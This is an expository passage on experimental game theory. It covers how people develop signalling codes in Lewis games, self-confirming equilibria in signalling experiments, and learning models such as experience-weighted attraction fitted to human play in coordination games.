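The philosopher David Lewis described a simple case in 1969. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees which of several states has occurred and sends a signal to a receiver. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. If the action fits the state, both players earn a reward. The signals have no meaning at the start, so the partners have to develop one as they play.

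Suppose there are two equally likely states, A and B, and two signals, # and %. The equilibria include two perfect codes and others in which the signals carry no information.

| Sender | Receiver | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| # in A, % in B | Reads # as A, % as B | 100% |
| % in A, # in B | Reads % as A, # as B | 100% |
| Same signal in both states | Same guess after both signals | 50% |

Game theorists call the uninformative outcome a pooling equilibrium. If the sender always sends #, the receiver learns nothing and may as well always guess A. If the receiver always guesses A, the sender gains nothing by changing signals.

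Pooling is easier to escape than joint safe play in a stag hunt, where the first person to switch to the better option loses money. Here, a sender who starts to favour % in state B loses nothing, because the receiver was ignoring the signals. Once that pattern exists, the receiver does better by reading % as B, which gives the sender a reason to use it consistently. Skyrms notes in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that in simple cases like this, standard models of evolution lead to a perfect code from almost every starting point.

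A hint may not be enough if one state is much more common. If A occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who always guesses A is right 90% of the time. Guessing B after seeing % is better than guessing A only if the sender is more than nine times as likely to send % in B as in A.

### Two states and changing partners

In *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998) found that small groups of senders and receivers could develop a shared code fairly quickly. Their participants had a lot of help. After each round they saw the whole group's choices from that round and all earlier ones. They had also practised with the letters a and b as both states and signals, which may have given them the idea of a code.

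In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) studied groups of twelve students at the University of California, Irvine. Each group had six senders and six receivers, who changed partners at random for 60 rounds. Each student learned only what had happened in their own match. The states and signals were symbols with no obvious connection, and the computer shuffled their order on the screen.

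All four groups with equally likely states developed a code, and by the 30th round most people were following it. Groups did worse when one state was more common. With a 90% chance of one state, four of eight groups failed to develop one. In three of these, receivers mostly guessed the common state whatever the signal. In the fourth, senders sent nearly the same signal in both states, but receivers kept acting on the signals when they would have done better to ignore them.

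Those groups had little opportunity to learn a code and little to gain from one. A sender saw the rare state only about six times in 60 rounds. The experimenters paid $4 for a success and $1 for a failure in a few randomly chosen rounds. Always guessing the common state therefore earned an average of $3.70 per paid round, compared with $4.00 for a perfect code. When the states were equally likely, guessing earned only $2.50.

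Cochran and Barrett (2020), in *How signaling conventions are established*, used almost the same design but varied the number of signals. The table combines their results with those of Bruner and colleagues. States were equally likely unless the table gives a percentage.

| States | Signals | Groups that came close to the best possible code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 11 of 12 |
| 2 (one occurs 70% of the time) | 2 | 7 of 8 |
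| 2 (one occurs 90% of the time) | 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 of 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 of 12 |

Even successful groups rarely reached 100%, because people forgot, experimented or stubbornly kept to a private code.

People were slower to coordinate when they had more signals than states. Most senders settled on one signal for each state, but different senders chose different ones, so receivers had to remember several signals for the same state. In all five successful groups with six signals, three signals came to mean one state, two came to mean the other, and one fell out of use. A receiver with a fixed partner would only have to learn that partner's signals.

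### Three or more states

With three states, partners can also get stuck with a code that is only partly informative. Suppose the sender uses # in both A and B, and either % or & in C. The receiver guesses between A and B after # and chooses C after the other two signals. They are always right in C and right half the time in A and B, so they succeed two thirds of the time overall. A perfect code would need a separate signal for B. But if only the sender changes and starts using & for B, the receiver will read it as C. If only the receiver changes and starts reading & as B, the partners will fail whenever the sender uses it for C.

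Cochran and Barrett report simulations in which players learn by simple reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat a choice each time it succeeds. These players miss the best code in about 9% of runs with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight.

It is less clear that people converge to good codes when there are three states and three signals. Of the ten groups that played this game, three developed good codes, and none of the other seven settled on a partly informative one. All ten were more successful in the last ten rounds than in the first ten, and they still seemed to be improving when the experiment ended. They may have needed more time or more information. Bruner and colleagues mention an earlier three-state experiment by Blume and others in which groups quickly found a full code, helped by signals that suggested their own meanings and a complete history of play.

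People settle on partly informative codes when their interests only partly agree. *The Effect of Message Space Size on Learning and Outcomes* (2008) reports this for a game with two messages, in which very few choices departed from the equilibrium.

Having too few signals causes a different problem. With three states and two signals, even the best code fails a third of the time, so players can't tell from a failure whether their code is bad. Four groups played this game for 90 rounds instead of 60 and did no better. The three groups that succeeded had all played two easier games first and found good codes in both. Cochran and Barrett suggest these players may have realised no code could always work, though they admit it could be a coincidence.

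### When to change and when to hold still

Cochran and Barrett also found that in the game with two states and two signals, about 90% of people repeated their first successful choice at the next opportunity, whereas simple reinforcement predicts 67%. But people readily dropped a choice that had worked for a long time if it then failed a few times in a row.

Under a rule called "win-stay/lose-shift with inertia", a player keeps a choice as long as it works and changes it only after a certain number of consecutive failures. Simulated players who changed after two failures matched the successful groups about eight times more closely than simple reinforcement did. People were also roughly a hundred times faster than simple reinforcement. But the comparison uses the most basic version of reinforcement, and a version that forgets old results would come closer. Some participants followed neither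 rule.

This way of learning may also help people avoid partly informative codes. A companion paper, *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), finds that it leads to the best code more reliably than simple reinforcement does.

Reluctance to change can be useful, because two partners who both react to every failure may never agree. Suppose the sender uses # for A and % for B, while the receiver reads them the other way round. State A occurs and they fail. The sender switches to % for A, and the receiver starts reading # as A. Now the sender sends % in both states and the receiver always guesses A, which works until B occurs. Then both switch again, which returns them to opposite codes. This cycle repeats forever, and they succeed only a third of the time, less often than if the receiver guessed at random.

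If the sender never changes, the receiver needs only one failure with each signal to learn the code. Some senders apparently realized this. One told the experimenters that their strategy was to choose a code and let the receivers learn it. Three senders never changed their first choices, but every receiver did.

### Fixed pairs who build a code

In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) had 76 fixed pairs in Trento, Italy, play for at least 60 rounds. Both partners saw the same list of geometrical figures, and each privately assigned a string of letters to every figure. In each round, the computer picked one partner as the sender and one figure to communicate. If both had assigned it the same string, each earned 10 points. The sender lost 2 or 3 points for each letter used. After a failure, the partners could see how their codes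 for that figure differed.

The list of figures grew during the session. Selten and Warglien counted a pair as having a common code if, in the last round, the partners agreed on every figure that had come up. Of the 57 pairs who eventually had six letters, 28 reached a common code, compared with 5 of the 19 pairs who never had more than three. The difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because pairs with few letters had to rely on the order of the letters to convey meaning, which people found hard.

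The success rate of about half is hard to compare with the higher rate among fixed pairs in the minimum-effort game. Those pairs could all see which number was best, whereas here many codes were equally good and the partners had to agree on several figures at once. The experiment had no groups with changing partners, so it doesn't show how much a fixed partner helped.

Selten and Warglien found that partners agreed more, and earned more, when one of them made most of the changes to their code. They interpret this as one partner leading and the other following, which avoids the confusion of both adjusting at once. Unlike a leader in the stag hunt, this leader doesn't have to give up earnings for several rounds, and only has to keep their code the same while the other adapts.

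Most of the common codes that pairs developed had no grammar and used an arbitrary string for each figure. This worked well enough when the same figures kept returning. In a later session, 17 pairs faced 36 new figures, each with a different combination of shape, inner mark and colour, and each figure appeared only once. Five pairs developed a grammar, using a letter or short string for each feature in a fixed order, so they could name figures they had never seen. They earned 635 points per pair on average, compared with 211 for the other twelve pairs, and every pair with a grammar earned more than every pair without one.

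When the stag hunt changed from round to round, most groups found a general principle, but fewer than a third of these pairs found a grammar, even though the experimenters had told them to expect new figures. A principle that one person can apply alone is probably easier to adopt than one that two people have to build together.

### When players don't know the payoffs

People can also play a game without knowing its payoffs, learning only what their own choices earned. *Learning under limited information* (Chen and Khoroshilov, 2003) analyses an experiment in which two players each requested between 1 and 12 units of a shared good per round for 150 rounds. Neither player saw the payoff rule or the other's request.

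The experiment compared two ways of splitting the cost. Under average-cost pricing, each player paid in proportion to their request. Under the serial rule, the player who requested less paid half of what the total cost would have been if both had requested that amount, and the other player paid the rest. Each version had only one equilibrium, so neither was a coordination game, but the results show when people can learn from their own payoffs alone.

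According to the experiment's payoff formula, a player with the lower valuation of the good earned 32.4 from requesting 4 units under the serial rule, provided the partner requested at least 4. Under average-cost pricing, the same request earned 16.4 if the partner requested 8 units and 0.4 if the partner requested 12. A player could therefore find the best low request by trial and error under the serial rule, but under average-cost pricing the payoff from each trial also depended on the partner's request.

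Requests converged under the serial rule and remained volatile under average-cost pricing. The serial rule produced more equilibrium play and higher joint earnings with both fixed and changing partners. Chen and Khoroshilov explain that under average-cost pricing, one player's experiment immediately changes the other's payoffs and prompts more experimenting. Keeping the same partner didn't solve this problem. Letting one player change requests only every five rounds made equilibrium play less common, though that player also had fewer chances to learn.

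Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2007), in *Selection dynamics and adaptive behavior without much information*, studied a true coordination game under similar conditions. As Chen and Khoroshilov describe it, groups of five people chose numbers from 0 to 100 for 40 to 75 rounds. With choices rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each player earned

payoff = 0.5 − |own choice − *ω* × *M* × (1 − *M*)|

where *M* is the group's median choice and *ω* is a constant that the experimenters varied between 2.44 and 3.87. Players didn't know this formula. The game has one equilibrium in which everyone chooses 0 and another in which everyone chooses 1 − 1/*ω*.

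First choices were indistinguishable from random ones, but the median soon converged to the higher equilibrium in every group. This is surprising for the larger values of *ω*. When *ω* is 3.87, the higher equilibrium is at about 74 on the original scale. If the median is 70 and everyone then chooses what would have been best in the last round, the median moves to 81, then 59, 94 and 23. The participants saw only their own payoffs, so they couldn't calculate these best choices, and their actual choices settled down.

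So people can coordinate while knowing almost nothing about the game. But both equilibria paid everyone 0.5, so the experiment can't show whether people who don't know the payoffs would find the efficient equilibrium if one paid more.

### Wrong beliefs that nobody tests

Players who don't see what other choices would have earned can hold a false belief indefinitely. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. But they may be wrong about the results of actions they never take, which a Nash equilibrium does not allow.

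*Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) reports a laboratory game in which a sender, who was either Red or Blue, chose In or Out. If the sender chose In, a receiver who didn't know the sender's colour chose square or triangle. The table gives the sender's payoff.

| Sender's colour | Out | In, receiver chooses square | In, receiver chooses triangle |
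|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15 | 20 | 16 |
| Blue | 15 | 18 | 5 |

Red senders should always choose In, but Blue senders should do so only if the receiver is more than 77% likely to choose square. Receivers do best by choosing square as long as more than a third of the senders who choose In are Red. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, every sender chooses In and every receiver chooses square. But a Blue sender who expects receivers to choose triangle will stay Out and never see what they do.

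Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara played 120 rounds with changing partners. They didn't know the other role's payoffs, and senders saw a receiver's choice only after choosing In. Senders kept one colour throughout in some sessions. In others they got a new colour at random each round, so they learned about receivers whenever they were Red.

In the last 20 rounds, receivers chose square more than 95% of the time, so a Blue sender earned about 17.4 on average by choosing In and 15 by choosing Out. Yet 49% of the permanently Blue senders chose Out in every one of those rounds. Among the senders whose colour changed, 33% chose Out in every one of those rounds in which they were Blue.

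The permanently Blue senders who settled on Out had hardly tried In. They had seen a median of 1.5 receiver choices before committing to their final choice, compared with 51 for those who settled on In. Many had probably given up on In after an early disappointment. In the first 20 rounds, receivers chose square only about 80% of the time, and In earned barely more than Out. Receivers then improved, but senders who had stopped choosing In couldn't see the improvement.

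Wrong beliefs don't explain every choice of Out. Senders whose colour changed had seen plenty of receiver choices, and a third of them still chose Out when they were Blue. Fudenberg and Vespa think some may have preferred a guaranteed 15 to a small risk of getting 5. The rate at which Blue senders chose In differed by about 18 percentage points between the two treatments, which is better evidence of the effect of missing information.

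In theory, people with more rounds ahead should experiment more. In the model in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017), patient senders try every signal they think might improve on their current best choice. Suppose a Blue sender believes that all receivers behave alike. Trying In once loses 10 if they choose triangle, but if they choose square it gains 3 in that round and in every later one. With 120 rounds to go, the trial is worthwhile if the sender sees even a 3% chance that receivers choose square. In the experiment receivers differed, so a single triangle was weak evidence, and senders who stopped trying In after seeing one gave up too soon.

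A Blue sender who stays Out could gain immediately by switching, even if no one else changed, whereas a pair stays at the safe equilibrium of a stag hunt because each partner correctly expects the other to play safe in the next round.

Long-term partners can have both problems. Each may correctly expect the other to play safe tomorrow but wrongly believe that the other would never follow a lead, and they won't discover this mistake if neither ever leads.

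## Learning models fitted to human play

When one partner leads by taking the risky action, this helps only if the second partner learns from it. What the second partner learns depends on how they treat a round in which they played safe and did fairly well, but would have done better by taking the risk too. Economists have written exact rules for this kind of learning and fitted them to people's choices in repeated games.

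### Two older rules

In reinforcement learning, a player keeps a value for each action and updates the value of the chosen action after each round based on its payoff, so they tend to repeat actions that have earned well. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses this rule as one of several models of how people play. It calls the rule non-strategic because the player learns only from their own payoffs and does not model the opponent.

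In fictitious play, the player uses the partner's past choices to estimate how likely the partner is to choose each action, then plays the best response to that estimate. The basic version counts every past round equally, while weighted fictitious play discounts older rounds, as Hyndman and colleagues did with γ.

The same round can push the two kinds of learner in opposite directions. In the 1,000/800 stag hunt with payoffs divided by 1,000, joint risky play pays 1, safe play pays 0.8 and a lone risky choice pays 0. If you play safe while your partner takes the risk, fictitious play makes you more confident that your partner will choose risky next time, whereas reinforcement makes you more likely to play safe again, because playing safe just earned you 0.8. If your partner kept choosing risky, a fictitious-play learner would eventually do the same, but a reinforcement learner would switch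 only after trying the risky action by chance.

### A model that contains both

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two rules in a model called experience-weighted attraction, or EWA. Each action *j* has an attraction *A*, and the player also has a running measure of experience, *N*. After round *t* the player updates both:

*N*(*t*) = *ρN*(*t*−1) + 1

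*A_j*(*t*) = [*φN*(*t*−1)*A_j*(*t*−1) + *w_j* × payoff*_j*(*t*)] / *N*(*t*)

Here payoff*_j*(*t*) is what action *j* earned, or would have earned, against the partner's actual choice. The weight *w_j* is 1 for the action the player chose and *δ* for every other action. The attractions then determine the next choice through a logit rule:

probability of action *j* = exp(*λA_j*(*t*)) ÷ the sum of exp(*λA_k*(*t*)) over every action *k*

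This is the same rule as in the logit equilibrium, with *λ* in place of 1/*μ*, except that attractions come from experience rather than correct expectations. A player with a high *λ* nearly always picks the most attractive action.

The parameter *δ* measures how heavily players weigh the payoffs they would have earned from other choices. At 0 they consider only what they earned, and at 1 a missed payoff counts as much as a real one. The parameter *φ* measures how long old attractions last. At 0 only the last round matters.

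The parameter *ρ* determines whether attractions behave like averages or totals. Suppose two partners with no earlier experience both play safe for ten rounds, and *φ* is 0.9. If *ρ* is also 0.9, the attraction of safe is a weighted average of past payoffs and stays at 0.8. If *ρ* is 0, it is a running total and reaches 5.2. With *λ* = 5, players still try the risky action about 2% of the time when *ρ* is 0.9, but practically never when *ρ* is 0. A low *ρ* therefore makes people keep repeating whatever they have been doing.

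Setting *δ* and *ρ* to 0 gives a simple form of reinforcement learning. Setting *δ* to 1 and *φ* equal to *ρ* gives weighted fictitious play. The player never explicitly forms a belief, but averaging what each action would have earned leads to the same choice as responding to beliefs. For example, if your partner chose risky in six of the last ten rounds, the risky action would have earned you 0.6 on average, which is also its expected payoff if you believe the partner is 60% likely to choose it.

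### One round of a stag hunt

Suppose a player starts with an attraction of 0.5 for each action and one round's worth of experience, and that *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.9. The player chooses safe and the partner chooses risky. Experience becomes 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. The new attractions are

safe: (0.9 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.8) / 1.9 = 0.66

risky: (0.9 × 1 × 0.5 + *δ* × 1) / 1.9

Safe gains 0.8 and risky gains *δ* × 1, so the round favours risky only if *δ* exceeds 0.8. In their 1997 working paper of the same title, Camerer and Ho reported that estimates of *δ* in three sets of experiments were generally around 0.5. At that value, the attraction of risky stays at 0.5, below that of safe. With *λ* = 5, the chance that the player chooses risky next falls from 50% to 31%, even though the partner has just chosen risky, as the player should want.

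| *δ* | Attraction of risky | Chance of choosing risky next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 63% |

The other possible rounds don't help much either. With *δ* at 0.5, each action gains the following amounts before the player divides by experience:

| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Safe gains | Risky gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.8 | 0 |
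| Safe | Risky | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Risky | Safe | 0.4 | 0 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.4 | 1 |

The risky action yields more only when both partners choose it. Two such learners can keep choosing it together, but only if they start that way or get there by accident.

The result depends on the game and on the estimate of *δ*. If safe paid 0.4 instead of 0.8, a leader could win over a player with a *δ* of 0.5. But 0.5 is only a typical value. Camerer and Ho's 1999 paper includes one coordination game, the median-action game, in which a group's median choice determines the benefit. They estimated a *δ* of about 0.85 for it. With safe paying 0.8, that is just above the threshold, and the player's chance of choosing risky would rise from 50% to 53%. The two estimates therefore differ on whether one risky choice by a leader helps or hurts, but the effect is small under both.

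A *δ* below 1 also helps explain how effort falls in the minimum-effort game. Suppose someone chooses 7 and the lowest effort is 4. They earn 70 cents but would have earned $1.00 by choosing 4. At *δ* = 0.5 the missed dollar counts as only 50 cents, so choosing 7 is reinforced more than choosing 4, and the player tends to stay at 7. If the lowest effort is 1, choosing 7 earns only 10 cents and the missed 70 cents counts as 35, so the player moves down. Under the simplest best-response theory, the player would drop to the previous round's minimum at once in both cases.

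### Parameters that adjust as people play

EWA has several free parameters, and critics objected that a model with so many can fit almost anything. Self-tuning EWA replaces most of them with functions of what the player has seen, leaving only *λ* to estimate. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, describe the most important of these functions, *φ*, as a change detector. For each of the partner's actions, it takes the share of all rounds so far in which the partner chose that action, and subtracts 1 if the partner chose it in the latest round. The surprise is the sum of the squares of the results, and *φ* is 1 minus half the surprise.

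If the partner has always done the same thing, the surprise is 0 and *φ* is 1, so the player forgets nothing. If the partner has played safe for nine rounds and plays risky in the tenth, the surprise is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 and *φ* drops to 0.19, so the player discards most of what they had learned. This seems sensible, since a partner who suddenly changes may have changed for good. Because *φ* varies, the same person can learn slowly in a stable partnership and quickly in an unstable one.

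But in this version *δ* also falls. In a game like the stag hunt it equals *φ*, so a surprised player discounts the past and also pays less attention to missed payoffs. Camerer and colleagues compare this to an animal that freezes when it senses danger. If a partner plays safe for five rounds and then switches to risky for good, *δ* is 0.31 in the first risky round and doesn't pass 0.8 until the seventh, or the eighth with the smoothing step that the researchers use in practice.

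In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, Ho, Camerer and Chong use a different function, which gives a missed payoff full weight if it is at least as large as the payoff received and no weight otherwise. With this function, a player who earned 0.8 and missed 1 would count the full 1 and immediately start moving toward risky. The two versions of the theory therefore make opposite predictions about the first round of a lead.

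### Predicting people the model has not seen

Camerer and colleagues tested these models on seven games. They estimated the parameters from 70% of the participants and then predicted each choice of the remaining 30%. Two of the games were coordination games, the median-action game and the continental divide game. In the continental divide game, each member of a group of seven chose a number from 1 to 14 and earned an amount that depended on that number and the group's median. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone chooses 3 and earns 60, and a better one in which everyone chooses 12 and earns 112.

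The table shows how often each model's most likely choice matched the person's choice. Random guesses would have been right 14% of the time in the median-action game and 7% in the continental divide game.

| Model | Median-action | Continental divide | All seven games, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWA | 79% | 47% | 49% |
| Self-tuning EWA | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| Weighted fictitious play | 82% | 25% | 40% |
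| Reinforcement learning | 74% | 45% | 46% |
| Logit equilibrium | 49% | 5% | 36% |

Weighted fictitious play predicted the right choice most often in the median-action game, but EWA's probabilities were more accurate. EWA gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 60%, compared with 55% for weighted fictitious play. With only 160 choices to predict, these differences are small. The game is also an easy test, because groups nearly always settled on their first-round median and a model that predicts repeated choices will do well.

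The continental divide game is harder because people moved from the middle of the range to one end or the other. Weighted fictitious play did much worse on it. Ho, Camerer and Chong found in *The Economics of Learning Models* that self-tuning EWA predicted play in new games as well as the original EWA model did, and reliably better than a logit equilibrium.

In the 1997 working paper, reinforcement models often fitted the choices used to estimate them better than belief models did, but predicted other choices worse. A close fit to past choices is therefore poor evidence that people learn by reinforcement.

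Camerer and Ho (1998), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games*, also asked whether everyone learns the same way. They fitted EWA to data from the minimum-effort and median-action games, allowing for two types of player with different parameters. People differed, but the parameters changed only slightly during an experiment. Such differences could matter a good deal for a pair, since a patient leader faces a different problem when the partner ignores missed payoffs than when the partner notices them.

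EWA does less well when people know little about the game. Chen and Khoroshilov compared three models on the median game in which players saw only their own payoffs. A payoff-assessment model did best, and EWA came second. In the payoff-assessment model, a player estimates what each action earns, updates the estimate only for the action they tried, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Players who don't know the payoff rule can't calculate what their other actions would have earned, so EWA gains little from including those forgone payoffs, the feature that distinguishes it from reinforcement learning.

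### Why the parameters are hard to pin down

The choices of a pair that has settled provide almost no information about *δ*. If both partners play safe in every round, the missed payoff from risky is 0, and multiplying it by *δ* leaves it at 0. If both play risky from the start, the risky action gains 1 and the safe one gains at most 0.8, so for any *δ* between 0 and 1 the model predicts that they will continue. Only rounds in which the partners fail to match distinguish a low *δ* from a high one, and successful pairs, which are of most interest, have few such rounds.

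Other parameters can offset each other. A player whose attractions grow large but who responds weakly to them may choose just like one with small attractions and a strong response. Ichimura and Bracht (2001) studied this kind of problem by simulating players with known parameters and checking how well statistical methods recovered them.

Bland's *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction* reanalyses an experiment by Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) in which people played a variant of rock-paper-scissors with changing partners. Even with 80 rounds per person, the plausible values of *ρ* for many individuals covered much of the range from 0 to 1. People with higher estimates of *φ* tended to have lower estimates of *λ*, with a correlation of about −0.68.

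Estimates can also be biased when researchers treat different people as if they were the same, which Wilcox showed in 2006 makes people look more like reinforcement learners than they are. Suppose nobody learns. Half of the players choose risky 90% of the time whatever happens, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Someone who chose risky in the last round will choose it again 82% of the time, while someone who chose safe will choose risky only 18% of the time. A researcher who assumes that everybody is alike will conclude that a player's last choice strongly affects the next one, when it only indicates which type of player they are.

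Bland's estimates show the bias. *δ* was 0.007 when he fitted one set of parameters to everyone, and averaged 0.072 when he let the parameters vary by person. Even the higher figure is close to pure reinforcement, so pooling doesn't explain why people in this experiment seemed to ignore missed payoffs. Those payoffs may have been less useful in rock-paper-scissors. Players meeting a new opponent have little reason to expect last round's best choice to be best again, whereas a partner in a coordination game usually behaves much the same from one round to the next.

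Estimates of *δ* range from below 0.1 in one game to about 0.85 in another, so an estimate from one kind of task is a weak basis for predicting how quickly someone will learn to coordinate in a different kind.

### First-round choices

In most of these tests, the researchers set the models' initial attractions from people's first-round choices, then used the models to predict later play. But the starting point often matters more than the learning rule. In the continental divide game, the five of ten groups with a first-round median below 7 all ended near the worse equilibrium, while the five that started above 7 ended near the better one. Almost any learning rule predicts this split when given the first-round choices, but none explains why a group started where it did.

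Camerer and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a model of how people reason before the first round. In the model, some players take no steps of reasoning and choose at random. Others take one step and respond to the random players, others take two steps and respond to a mixture of players who take none or one, and so on. In most of the data, the average was between one and two steps. Combined with self-tuning EWA, this model predicted choices almost as well as a version that used the first-round data.

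The model fits the 1,000/800 stag hunt badly, however. Someone who takes one step of reasoning thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action, and plays safe. Someone who takes two steps is even less confident that the partner will take the risk, and also plays safe. Only people who take no steps, and so choose at random, take the risk, and they do so half the time. With an average of one step, 37% of players take no steps, so about 18% of first-round choices should be risky. With an average of two steps, the figure is 7%. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues and by Clark and colleagues, 57% and 43% of people chose the risky action in the first round. Many people apparently start out hoping that a stranger will see the same good outcome they do, which the model doesn't account for.

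Machine learning has improved predictions of people's first choices in a game. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2017) trained an algorithm on choices in one-off games and looked for games that it predicted correctly and the economists' models did not. Based on the pattern they found, they added a parameter to the best existing model, which improved its predictions. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) tested models on a follow-up experiment whose data had not been used to fit them. Nash equilibrium accounted for 26% of the variation in choices. A model with one step of reasoning, noise and attitudes to risk accounted for 76%, which rose to 85% when neural networks supplied some of its parts. Behavioural models therefore already capture most of what is predictable about a first choice, but a model that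 predicts well on average across many games may still predict poorly for the stag hunt.

### Players who look ahead

An EWA learner responds to the past and never considers how today's choice will affect the partner tomorrow. EWA therefore doesn't easily explain why most of the fixed pairs from Texas climbed to 7. These pairs saw only the lower of their two efforts, so if one partner jumped from 1 to 7 while the other stayed at 1, the other saw no change. A learner who responds to what they see would have no reason to choose a higher number, however much weight they put on missed payoffs.

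Camerer, Ho and Chong therefore developed a version with sophisticated players, who know that others learn. EWA is the special case in which nobody is sophisticated. In a single game with changing partners, a sophisticated player predicts which choice the learners are moving toward and makes it before they do. With a fixed partner, a sophisticated player can also teach, by working out how each choice would change the partner's attractions and adding up the resulting payoffs over the remaining rounds.

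The model improved predictions considerably in beauty contest games, in which people pick numbers from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Ordinary EWA and belief models captured the movement toward 0 but underestimated its speed. Reinforcement learning was far too slow, because most players win nothing in a given round and so have nothing to learn from. Adding sophisticated players who moved toward 0 ahead of the others removed much of the error.

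People might also learn about whole strategies. Suppose your partner copies your last move, and you have both been playing safe. If you try risky, you earn 0 in the first round, and someone who learns about single actions takes this as a reason to stop. Someone comparing "keep choosing risky" with "keep choosing safe" over six rounds would see that risky pays more, because it earns 0 + 5 = 5 and safe earns 4.8.

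Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *A Generalized Approach to Belief Learning in Repeated Games*, modified three learning models, including self-tuning EWA, so that players choose among simple strategies of this kind. They compared the results with human play in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and chicken. The versions with strategies came substantially closer to what people did than the versions with single actions. Learning models can therefore account for play in fixed pairs without assuming that anyone calculates the effect of a lead in advance. However, a player needs several rounds to try out one strategy, so a partnership of ten rounds allows only a few trials.

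### Simple models against machine-learned ones

If people learn in a way that economists haven't thought of, a flexible algorithm trained on enough choices should predict their behavior better than economists' models do. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, made this comparison for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 people. When a match is likely to last long enough, the game resembles a stag hunt, because a player does better by cooperating if the partner also intends to cooperate, and worse if not.

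Their model has six parameters. In it, people use what they learned in earlier matches only to decide whether to cooperate in the first round of a new one. The more they earned in matches they started by cooperating, the more likely they are to start that way again. After the first round, partners who both cooperated keep cooperating, and partners who both defected keep defecting. If only one cooperated, each cooperates in the next round with a probability of about one third.

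This simple model predicted average cooperation in new sessions at least as well as the machine-learning methods. It significantly outperformed them when the researchers used the first halves of some sessions to predict the second halves of others. Letting the model's players differ from one another did not noticeably improve its predictions. This is consistent with Wilcox, because differences between people can largely cancel out in a session's average and still distort estimates of how individuals learn. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder add that people who learn identically can behave very differently because they met different partners early on, so researchers may also exaggerate how much people differ.

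In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) got a different result for rock-paper-scissors. They used a language model to write and repeatedly improve short programs that predict a player's next move, using about 129,000 choices from 411 people who each played against simple bots. The programs predicted better than a version of EWA that the researchers had extended to keep separate attractions for every two-round history. They needed the extension because standard EWA assumes that people change partners every round, so it can't represent learning about one particular opponent.

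The best simple program for human players combined values for actions with predictions of the opponent's moves, which is the idea behind EWA. The improvement seems to come more from the details than from a new principle. Wang and colleagues caution that a program can predict people's choices well without matching their actual causes. Their participants were also trying to outguess a bot in a game with no outcome that was good for both players, so the exact programs may not apply to partners who want to coordinate.

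Matching average behaviour is a modest achievement. *Algorithmic Cooperation*, by Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, compared people with reinforcement-learning algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Largely the same conditions made both cooperate more, but people and algorithms tended to use different strategies, so someone who looked only at how cooperation rates changed with the payoffs could mistake one for the other.

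### How fast people should learn

In the earlier stag hunt example, the partner switches to risky for good after five rounds of joint safe play. The table shows how many risky choices each kind of learner must see before the risky action becomes more attractive, if the learner keeps playing safe in the meantime. This number depends on *φ* and *δ* but not on *ρ*.

| Learning rule | *φ* | *δ* | Risky choices needed |
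|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last round | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.8 | 1 | 6 |
| EWA, roughly as estimated for the median-action game | 0.8 | 0.85 | 12 |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| EWA with the typical *δ* | Any | 0.5 | Never |
| Reinforcement learning | Any | 0 | Never |

Reducing *δ* from 1 to 0.85 doubles the wait from six rounds to twelve. The leader needs four good rounds to make up for each round of waiting, so recovering the loss takes 24 good rounds when *δ* is 1 and 48 when it is 0.85.

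In practice, "never" means "not until the player tries risky by accident". Each risky choice by the leader raises the attraction of risky a little, which makes an accident more likely. For a learner with a *δ* of 0.5, *φ* and *ρ* of 0.9, a *λ* of 5 and a long history of joint safe play, the chance of trying risky in a given round starts at about 2% and rises to about 8% by the leader's tenth risky choice. The chance of trying it at least once over those ten rounds is 38%.

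People are often faster than this. In the pairs that Hyndman and colleagues saw converge after one partner took the lead, the other usually followed within three rounds, though those pairs played different games and the comparison excludes slow pairs. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* found that EWA predicted how quickly people switched strategies better than a belief-based rule, which got only the direction right. So EWA isn't always too slow, but it seems most likely to be too slow when a player can see what their partner is trying to do.

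Learning can also lead quickly to a bad outcome. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, a pair that starts with one cooperator and one defector settles after about two more rounds on average, and four times out of five it settles on mutual defection. More experience doesn't reliably correct this. In simulated sessions of 10,000 matches where cooperation was neither clearly safe nor clearly risky, the 90% range for the final cooperation rate still ran from 0% to 79%.

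## People paired with machines that adapt

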